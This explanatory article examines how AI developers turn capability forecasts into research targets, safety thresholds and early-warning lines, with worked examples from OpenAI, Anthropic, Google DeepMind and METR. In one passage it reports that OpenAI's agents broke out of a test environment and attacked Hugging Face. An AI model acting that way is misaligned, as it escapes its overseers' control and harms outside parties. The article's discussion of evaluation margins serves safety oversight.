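# Using AI capability and risk forecasts as internal targets or pass thresholds

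## What separates a forecast from a target, a threshold and a commitment?

Companies that build advanced AI models try to predict what those models will be able to do and how much harm they could cause. They use these predictions to inform budgets, research plans and safety rules, and some predictions take on a second use. A company that expects its models to do a junior researcher's work by a certain autumn may make that its goal. Another company that expects its models to have dangerous biological skills within a year may decide in advance which test result will lead it to restrict access to them. The same number can serve as a prediction and in these other roles, but its meaning changes because each use can go wrong in a different way.

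A forecast states what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability, and it fails by being inaccurate. A target is a result that an organisation tries to bring about, usually by a date, and it fails when the organisation misses it. A threshold marks the point at which an action is due. It fails by triggering too late for the action to help, or so early that the effort is wasted. A commitment is a promise to act in a stated way, and it fails when whoever made it breaks it, which can happen even if every forecast was right.

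Other fields made most of these distinctions before AI companies needed them. In *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of their OTexts forecasting textbook, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos define forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows. They define goals as what one would like to happen, and planning as looking for actions that would make the forecast match the goal. They complain that businesses often confuse the three and set goals without forecasting whether the goals are realistic.

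McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, draws a similar distinction for software projects, where forecasts are usually called "estimates". One of his example targets is having version 2.1 of a product ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. The show's fixed date gives the business a good reason for the target but is no evidence that the team can meet it. McConnell defines a commitment as a promise to deliver specified functions at a given quality by a given date. It may be more ambitious or more cautious than the estimate.

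Thresholds are risk management tools, and they differ in what they measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers several kinds. A compute threshold counts the computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but misses small models that are dangerous. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of harm, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It relates most directly to what people care about, but AI has no comparable record of past failures for estimating that probability. Most companies have settled on the capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards or a new decision.

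### Terms from AI safety policies

Companies publish capability thresholds in frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies link what a model can do to the safeguards around it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve such policies in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic's AI research threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI progress.

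A company can add a lower, early-warning threshold that gives it time to act before a model crosses the capability threshold. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin, and it has to cover both the progress models make between tests and the tests' errors. A pass mark is a score or risk estimate that a model or safeguard must meet before training or release goes ahead. METR quotes one from xAI, which requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

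Companies run capability evaluations to test what a model can do, mostly for abilities that could cause serious harm. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training to get a model to show its full ability. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous question in a plain test may answer it after someone finds the right prompt.

Such results are often reported as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it at 50% and at 80%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model should succeed on about half of two-hour tasks now. It doesn't predict anything about a future date, though the 50% is easy to misread as part of a forecast. The time horizon also depends on the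 tasks in the test. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of the measure, it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised dozens of the old ones, so a company that sets a goal as a time horizon has to say which version it means.

### March, September and June

Suppose that in January a team at a company forecasts when AI will be able to break into a corporate network without human help. The team gives a 10% chance that this will happen by the start of March, 50% by the start of September and 90% by the start of the following June. Different people in the company should use different dates from this one forecast.

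| Use | Date | Chance that the capability has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch target | near March | about 10% |
| Central forecast | September | 50% |
| Delivery promise | near June | about 90% |
| Safeguards ready | March or earlier | 10% or less |

A stretch target belongs near March because it is meant to get work done sooner, and the people who set it accept that they will probably miss it. Google's goal-setting system, OKRs (objectives and key results), separates committed goals from aspirational ones. According to What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, the expected score for a committed goal is 1.0 and any miss calls for an explanation. Aspirational goals, as What Matters' *Committed vs. Aspirational OKRs* explains, exceed a team's ability by design, and teams normally fall short of them. An outsider who sees the team miss a March stretch target therefore learns very little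 about its forecasting skill. The target may also change the odds, because a team that drops other work to meet it can raise its 10% chance of success and should then issue a new forecast.

The September forecast means that the team gives the capability an even chance of arriving by then. If it arrives in May, that doesn't prove the team right or wrong, because one event is little evidence of whether a probability was accurate. Forecasters are judged over many events by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. When a well-calibrated team gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

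People estimate the tails of a forecast badly. Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which participants gave ranges that were supposed to be 90% certain, then guessed what share of their own ranges held the true value. The average guess was 6 in 10, which suggests they had never meant 90%. O'Reilly's *Software Estimation Tips*, a list from McConnell's book, warns against "90% confident" estimates without a quantitative basis. This matters for the example because the delivery promise and the safeguards both depend on the tails rather than the middle.

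A promise to customers should be set for around June, when the chance of breaking it has fallen to 10%. June would be far too late for safeguards, because there is a 90% chance that the capability arrives first. That chance falls to 50% if the safeguards are due in September, and is still 10% if they are due in March.

The split depends on which mistake does more harm. Let F be the probability that the capability has arrived by a given date, *a* the loss from each month in which finished safeguards sit idle, and *b* the loss from each month in which the capability exists without them. Postponing the safeguards by a month avoids a loss of *a* with probability 1 − F and adds a loss of *b* with probability F. The expected loss is therefore lowest when *a*(1 − F) = *b*F, which gives F = *a*/(*a* + *b*). March, where F is 0.1, is the right date if an unprotected month is nine times as harmful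 as an idle one. If it is ninety-nine times as harmful, the right date is before March, when F is 0.01.

For the delivery promise, the worse mistake is to set the date too early. If a month of lateness does nine times as much harm as a month of needless caution, the same reasoning gives F = 0.9, which is June. The same forecast and the same nine-to-one ratio therefore produce two dates fifteen months apart, and neither is the team's central forecast.

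### Two directions of pressure

The same test result can count towards both a research target, which gives people a reason to want a high score, and a safety threshold, which gives them a reason to want a low one. For example, a company might want its model to reach 80% on a test of hacking skill by September, while its safety policy names 80% on the same test as the capability threshold. A score of 78% would disappoint the research group but relieve anyone who hopes to release the model without new safeguards.

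What staff want can affect a score without anyone falsifying anything, because elicitation leaves so much room for judgement. Staff who need a high score can try more prompts, add tools and report the best configuration, while those who want a low one can stop early. METR warns that evaluations without a dedicated effort at elicitation may significantly underestimate what a model can do, and seven of the twelve policies it reviewed address the problem. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. A score below a safety threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a score above it, at least when the test measures the right skill.

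This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

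David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly correlated with skill, so the tallest candidates are not the best ones. In a capability test, the difference between score and true ability may be luck. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then when a model scores ten points above average, the best estimate of its true ability is only five points above average. A tester who knows this can correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee, because the link between measure and goal holds over the familiar range and then fails outside it. For example, a coding test that tracks usefulness among weak models may stop tracking it among strong ones.

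*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the other two mechanisms. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so improving the measure may not advance the goal. One example is drilling a model on questions that resemble the test. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose.

Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that its strength depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. In the weak version of the law, optimising the measure further stops helping the goal. In the strong version, it harms the goal, which is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to look for distortion in a capability score that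 has become a target, but it does not prove that the score is distorted or show by how much.

### How a number changes role

In the worked example, September starts as a forecast. A research manager copies it onto a roadmap, where readers take it as a target. The security team plans from the roadmap and schedules its safeguards for September too, which leaves an even chance that they come too late. Then an executive mentions September to investors, who take it as a promise. Each step looks like ordinary communication, and nobody decided that a 50% date should also serve as a target, a safeguard deadline and a promise.

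McConnell described the same shift from estimate to commitment in an interview with Software Engineering Radio. Business people ask how long a project will take, the technical staff say they think it will take until 15 January, and the business people then treat that date as a commitment. Often they had a date in mind before they asked. McConnell recommends using the estimate to check whether the commitment is sensible.

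Pressure can also move a forecast date earlier before anyone promises it. *Twenty Percent*, a column by P. G. Armour in Communications of the ACM, describes a plan that starts with about a 50% chance of success. Managers cut what they take for padding and ask what the estimate would be if the system were simpler or fewer people left. The estimators give way until they can argue convincingly that any further cut is absurd, which Armour puts at about a 20% chance. If the chance of success rises in a straight line between March and September, that would turn the September forecast into a promise for the middle of April. Armour infers the 20% from surveys in which only about one software project in five succeeded. That inference is weak, because the surveys could look the same if poor forecasters had sincerely believed their plans had a 50% chance.

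An experiment that Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, reports in a set of slides gives better evidence that a wished-for number influences a forecast. Software professionals estimated the work needed for a system. One group first read that the customer thought 50 hours was reasonable, and another read that the customer thought 1,000 was. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the matter and that they must not let the customer's expectation influence their estimates. The first group's estimates averaged 99 hours and the second group's 555, compared with 456 for people who had seen no figure. Most participants said that the figure had not affected them at all. The effect may well be smaller in bids for real work, where a bad estimate costs money.

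Once a forecast also serves as a target or commitment, it becomes hard to learn from its record. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, followed projects at a Norwegian software company and asked for the "most likely effort" of each. Most of the estimates they received were something else, usually the most likely effort plus a buffer, or the effort implied by the price agreed with the customer. Projects with true most-likely estimates overran by 11% on average, while projects with buffered estimates came in 8% under. After the researchers removed the buffers, both groups had overrun by roughly the same amount. The two groups had estimated about equally well, but a manager looking at the raw figures would have judged one better than the other.

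One of the three researchers had also worked on a project that met its fixed deadline only because the team cut back its testing, which made the forecast look accurate to outsiders. An AI developer could likewise hit a release date by shortening its safety tests.

Grimstad and colleagues recommend using separate terms for separate quantities and not letting the people in charge of a bid also estimate the most likely effort. McConnell's tips include an easier precaution, which is to ask whether a single figure is an estimate or a target and what probability goes with it. Readers could ask this about the date OpenAI attached to its goal of an automated research intern.

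## How do AI companies turn capability forecasts into research goals?

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Press reports differ on whether these dates were predictions or targets. The Information called them a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* presented them as aims.

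Altman's words support reading the dates as either forecasts or goals. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called both dates "plausible", which could mean a 20% chance or an 80% one, and he called the goals the "core thrust of our research program". He didn't present them as a commitment. "We may totally fail at this goal," he said, adding that the potential impact was large enough that the public should know about it anyway.

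OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that within a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. It expected systems to handle tasks that take days or weeks "soon". OpenAI turned that trend into a goal by picking a level of ability along it, giving that level a job title and setting a month for reaching it.

### What a date does inside a laboratory

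A dated goal helps a company decide who gets computing power and staff. Altman said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. A company has to arrange for that many long before using them. A shared date also lets teams that depend on one another plan together. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the goal had become OpenAI's "North Star". The goal brought together work on reasoning models, on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

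Companies also need the same people and chips for other work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then moved researchers into safety work and paused some training. Its president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

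In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* observes that restricting one model may move research elsewhere without slowing it overall.

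OpenAI had set a dated goal before, that time with a stated computing budget. In July 2023 it founded a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. That plan, too, involved building an automated researcher, a roughly human-level one that would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions.

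Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, spreading its work across other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

The four years would have run until July 2027, so OpenAI abandoned the target well before the deadline. The team could see within months that OpenAI was not meeting its 20% compute commitment. A goal with a deadline but no resources has little effect inside a laboratory, and outsiders who wait for the deadline learn of the problem late. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI said the planned system would use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but it did not say what other projects would give up for it.

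### From "accelerating researchers" to "a few days"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first of its two goals met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) bases the claim on "our measurements" and defines a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

Pachocki had described the intern differently at the start. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, a second-hand account of the livestream, reports that he described it as a system that could significantly speed up researchers' work by using massive computation. That description is about the effect on people's work, while the September definition is about the tasks a system can do. A system could meet either one and fail the other. It might save researchers hours a day by doing thousands of ten-minute jobs but never finish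 a task of several days, or it might finish such tasks but need so much checking that nobody saves time.

The change does not seem to have been a last-minute attempt to make the goal easier to meet, since Heaven's article already had the "few days" wording in March 2026, half a year before the deadline. But none of these descriptions sets a success rate, names a set of test tasks or limits how much a person may help. A system that finished one multi-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every hour, could arguably satisfy the September definition, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a miss.

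OpenAI could easily have written a testable version of its goal. In October 2025, it could have set aside a hundred research tasks that each take a skilled person two to five days, and promised to declare a miss if its system, given at most two corrections per task, failed more than half of them. These numbers are arbitrary, but it is important to choose some before the results come in.

Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Anthropic also grades itself with its R&D Automation Index. A company that grades itself chooses how to settle every doubtful case, after telling the public which answer it hopes for. Its result can still be correct, and it has access to internal work that outsiders lack.

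### Do the figures test the definition?

Most of the September evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

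These figures measure inputs. A researcher who starts four agents on the same problem and throws away all four results adds to both the agent-workdays and the spending. Readers can easily misread the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warns that it may sound like three additional researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each human day, although OpenAI had claimed only 3.1 days of effort. OpenAI reused the number in *The work now within reach*, a post about what businesses can gain from its products, as evidence that more capable AI makes more work worth doing.

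Success rates by task length match the definition more closely. For each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents, an AI classifier estimated how long a person would have taken and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI reported that success generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. It also reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

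Those interventions do not refute the claim, because the definition allows for human direction and human interns need correcting too. The length of the tasks is a bigger problem, because eight hours is only one working day and the definition requires a few working days.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November 2026 supplied rates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
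|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, unaided agents in October could complete about half of tasks that take roughly two or three hours. Three working days, or 24 hours, is about ten times as long. If OpenAI had defined its intern as a system that completes half of three-day tasks without help, these success rates would suggest that it was still clearly short of its goal a month after the declaration.

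In the September data, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention, so the total success rate was more than double the unaided rate. If the same proportion held in October, when the unaided rate was 35%, the total would be above 70%. This estimate is rough because it combines two periods and assumes that both posts count interventions in the same way. Still, it makes the claim of a supervised intern more believable for tasks of up to a day. The headline figures don't include a success rate for tasks of several days.

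OpenAI warns that the rise in success may also come partly from researchers changing which tasks they give agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). This effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, raising monitoring from 20% to 60% of the tasks would raise overall success from about 36% to about 57%, even if the agents had not improved.

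The September rates also leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeeded in 40 out of 100 sessions, failed in 40, and the other 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%. If all the unclear sessions were actually failures, the true rate would be 40%.

In the November report, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. This direct comparison with a person is closer to Pachocki's original description than to the declared definition. But it measures a stated preference, and all 28 researchers work for OpenAI.

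### Is OpenAI's research actually faster?

OpenAI claimed less than the label "research intern" might suggest. It called its measurements preliminary and wrote that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as the usage figures. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks limit how fast the work can go. If agents eliminated half of the time a project takes and left the other half unchanged, the project would only go twice as fast, however many agents were running.

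Usage kept rising after the declaration, and the median researcher's daily spending reached $2,400 in October, about four times the August figure. Infobae reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October. This isn't directly comparable to August's 3.1, which OpenAI counted per human workday. For someone who works five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday.

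Progress in the models themselves has sped up much less, if at all. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI used an internal version of a capability index from the research institute Epoch AI and found that frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Models take months to develop, so a speed-up from this summer's agents might not show yet. For now, the index provides little evidence that the elevenfold rise in agent use since May has increased research by a similar amount.

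### How much code does AI write?

Forecasts about AI-written code raise the same difficulty, because companies count code in several ways. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant.

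The 90% forecast was due to come true by September 2025. In October, Amodei acknowledged that some people thought it had been wrong, but said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the figure was 70% to 90% across the company and about 90% for Claude Code, its coding tool. The forecast was therefore roughly right for Anthropic, though perhaps a little early, but it was wrong for software in general.

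Google's reports show this, although Google changed what it counted over time. The early figure comes from *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), a post by Google researchers, and the later ones come from executives on investor calls.

| Date | Google's figure | What Google counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% | Characters from accepted AI suggestions, as a share of those plus typed characters; pasted text left out |
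| October 2024 | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Checked-in code that involved accepted AI suggestions |
| February 2026 | About 50% | Code that coding agents wrote and engineers reviewed |

The figures measure different things, as the last column shows, so they don't mean that Google's use of AI halved during the summer of 2024 and took until 2026 to recover. The February 2026 figure is the closest to what Amodei seems to have meant. It was well short of 90% five months after his deadline, even though Google builds its own AI models.

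Companies can also choose a favourable piece of software to report on. The product lead for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, told Ars Technica in December 2025 that he thought "the vast majority of Codex is built by Codex", according to a repost on SoylentNews. The engineers who build a coding agent are probably its keenest users, so the share of their code that it writes is a poor guide to the rest of the company, let alone the industry.

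Even a carefully measured share of code is a weak sign of research progress. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and now writes 50 while an agent writes 450. AI's share has risen from zero to 90%, but the engineer still writes half as much as before, and nobody knows yet whether the extra 400 lines are useful. A manager who set a 90% target could meet it by letting agents write longer programs. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* nonetheless reports that "output" for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. The sentence is about the use of agents, so the number very likely refers to the text that agents generate, not to research.

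### What OpenAI now says about March 2028

Altman left the second goal undefined from the beginning. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means". But Pachocki's description in October 2025 was fairly demanding. He spoke of a fully automated system that could complete large research projects independently.

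By June 2026 OpenAI had become more cautious. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports on a plan in which Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may do "a significant fraction of our research" alongside OpenAI's own researchers. They called this an "internal belief", which makes it a forecast, but the plan also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. The Decoder leaves open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) notes that OpenAI filed draft documents for a stock market listing on the day it published the plan. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid statements that investors could take as promises.

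In September OpenAI again called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 a target and reported "strong progress" towards it, now describing the researcher as working under human supervision. On the same day Pachocki published an essay in which, Kahn reports, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and warned that no laboratory had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI could therefore miss the date for a good reason, such as slowing down for safety, and outsiders would then learn little about how accurate the original forecast was.

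OpenAI qualified its goal again in the November update, writing that its reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI with ever less human involvement. Altman said that month that he and Brockman strongly disagreed with the idea of gradually handing control to AI. These statements don't rule out the 2028 goal, because an AI researcher could work under human supervision.

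The update also has evidence on where research ideas come from, which matters more for a "researcher" than for an "intern". Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who run the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

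How OpenAI grades itself in March 2028 will depend on which wording of its goal it uses. In August 2026, its agents ran for three times as many hours as its researchers worked, so the company could argue that they were doing a significant fraction of its research, in tandem with people, nineteen months early. Under Pachocki's original wording, OpenAI is still far from the goal, because in October its agents could finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

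## How do forecasts enter safety thresholds?

A company with a safety threshold needs its safeguards ready before a model gains the dangerous ability, so it can't wait for the outcome the way OpenAI can wait until March 2028 to check its research forecast. Companies test for such abilities only from time to time. A model that scores well below the threshold in January may cross it in March, months before the next test in July. Anyone who relies on the January result until July is implicitly forecasting how much the model will improve in between.

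Constant testing is impractical, though it would solve the problem. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) explained that serious tests are slow and will probably require extra training of the model under test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) estimates that testing a model near a threshold for specific dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise questions. A model can also become more capable after its developer finishes training it, as users find better prompts and tools or if someone steals the model and trains it further.

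### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early so that it would not accidentally train a model into the next level. It measured this margin in "effective compute", which is roughly the computation a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in training technique. If a company doubles its computation and makes training twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

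Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that triggers the tests and the level where the danger begins. Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, a model is at 99 units during one test, just below the trigger, and reaches 396 by the next. Effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before reaching 600, which gives the testers time to work.

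Nobody knew how much effective compute would make a model dangerous, so the sixfold buffer depended on a prediction of how ability grows with scale. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic set the trigger at passing half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. This makes the test sensitive, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a task about 65% of the time. Anthropic called the 50% threshold conservative and said it had chosen it to create the buffer. But showing that this threshold leaves a sixfold gap in effective compute would require measuring how the share of tasks passed changes with effective compute.

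The policy also required a forecast of each model's capabilities before training, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. Anthropic described these forecasts as "not hard commitments" and used them only to inform people such as its executives and board, so they triggered no action. The safety of the whole scheme depended on a different forecast, which was implicit in the buffer.

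The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy lists where the company fell short in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not make "confident buffer predictions" with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

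This admission leaves the size of the buffer in that domain unknown. If the buffer had been threefold, the danger in the example would have begun at 300 units. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then have been about a third past that level by the next test.

The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. This may make the tests better, but it also gives the model twice as much time to improve between rounds.

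### Forecasts as part of the safety case

By 2025 Anthropic had made forecasting part of its assessment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or when six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect.

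To keep its existing safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. Its staff had to describe the likely threats, run tests and try seriously to elicit the model's capabilities. They also had to make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests.

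Anthropic did not say what probability counted as "unlikely". It called the forecasts an open research question and hoped to make them reliable enough for judging risk, which suggests it did not yet trust them for this. The policy had other protections against a bad forecast. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the safeguards were ready. If staff could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

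The policy also set an early-warning line based on task length. Anthropic would assume a model was below the policy's thresholds for automated AI research until the model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once it could, the company would start testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

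### Early-warning lines at Google DeepMind and in METR's template

Google DeepMind (2024) built its policy around "early warning evaluations", which it planned to run often enough to have notice before a model reached one of its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, one of its researchers explained that the tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes critical. The researcher said the tests were definitely not hard enough to show that a model had reached the point where radical action is justified, and that building tests for that point would need more work. A company with only the easier tests can tell that a model is approaching the threshold but may struggle to tell when the model has reached it.

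In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "alert threshold" is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the safety buffer. The framework doesn't state the size of that buffer or the rate of progress it assumes, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular threshold is low enough.

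METR proposed a more explicit use of forecasts in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. The developer tests models of different sizes and fits a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to training compute. It then extends the curve to estimate the compute at which a model would cross the threshold.

Suppose three models, each trained with four times the compute of the one before, score 10%, 20% and 30% on a test of hacking skill, and the threshold is 50%. If the pattern continues, another fourfold increase will bring the score to 40%, and a sixteenfold increase will bring it to 50%. The developer could use this forecast to justify the fourfold run but not the sixteenfold one. But if the fourfold increase adds 20 points instead of 10, the model will reach the threshold during a run that was forecast to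 stay below it.

In METR's template, the developer has to make this argument in a written safety case before it scales up, and a third party has to approve it. The developer regularly tells its chief executive when it expects to reach the thresholds that trigger stricter rules. It tests again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months, whichever comes first.

METR also asks the developer to publish two scores for each threshold. The lower is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't reached the threshold. The higher is the developer's best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. If these were 30% and 50%, outsiders could compare the 20-point safety margin with how fast scores had been rising.

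### An early-warning line in hours

The same reasoning gives a simple formula when the threshold is a time horizon. Suppose testers measure a horizon of *m* hours today. With better elicitation, the same model might have a horizon *g* times as long. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(Δ/*d*) during the Δ months until the next test. By then the horizon could be *m* × *g* × 2^(Δ/*d*). For this to stay below a threshold of *T* hours, today's measurement has to be below

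A = T / (g × 2^(Δ/d))

which is the early-warning line.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 40 hours, the elicitation gap is 1.5 and tests are six months apart. If the doubling time is four months, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives a safety margin of about 4.2, and dividing 40 hours by that margin puts the line at about 9.4 hours.

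| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Total margin | Early-warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 times | 6.0 times | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.2 times | 9.4 hours |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 14.7 hours |

Measured doubling times have varied across about this range, depending on the years and models included, so the choice of trend can more than double the line. A company that wants to delay its safeguards has a reason to choose the slower trend, and the formula doesn't prevent this.

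If the company assumes a doubling time of seven months when it is actually four, a model measured at just under 14.7 hours raises no alarm, although its real horizon is already about 22 hours. The model reaches 40 hours about three and a half months later, and the company doesn't find out for another two and a half months. If the company instead assumes three months when the doubling time is actually seven, the alarm goes off at a measured 6.7 hours, when the model's real horizon is 10 hours and the 40-hour threshold is still 14 months away.

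Testing more often allows a higher line. With a four-month doubling time, testing every three months would raise the line from 9.4 hours to about 15.9. Even with continuous testing, it could rise only to 26.7 hours, because the elicitation gap would remain.

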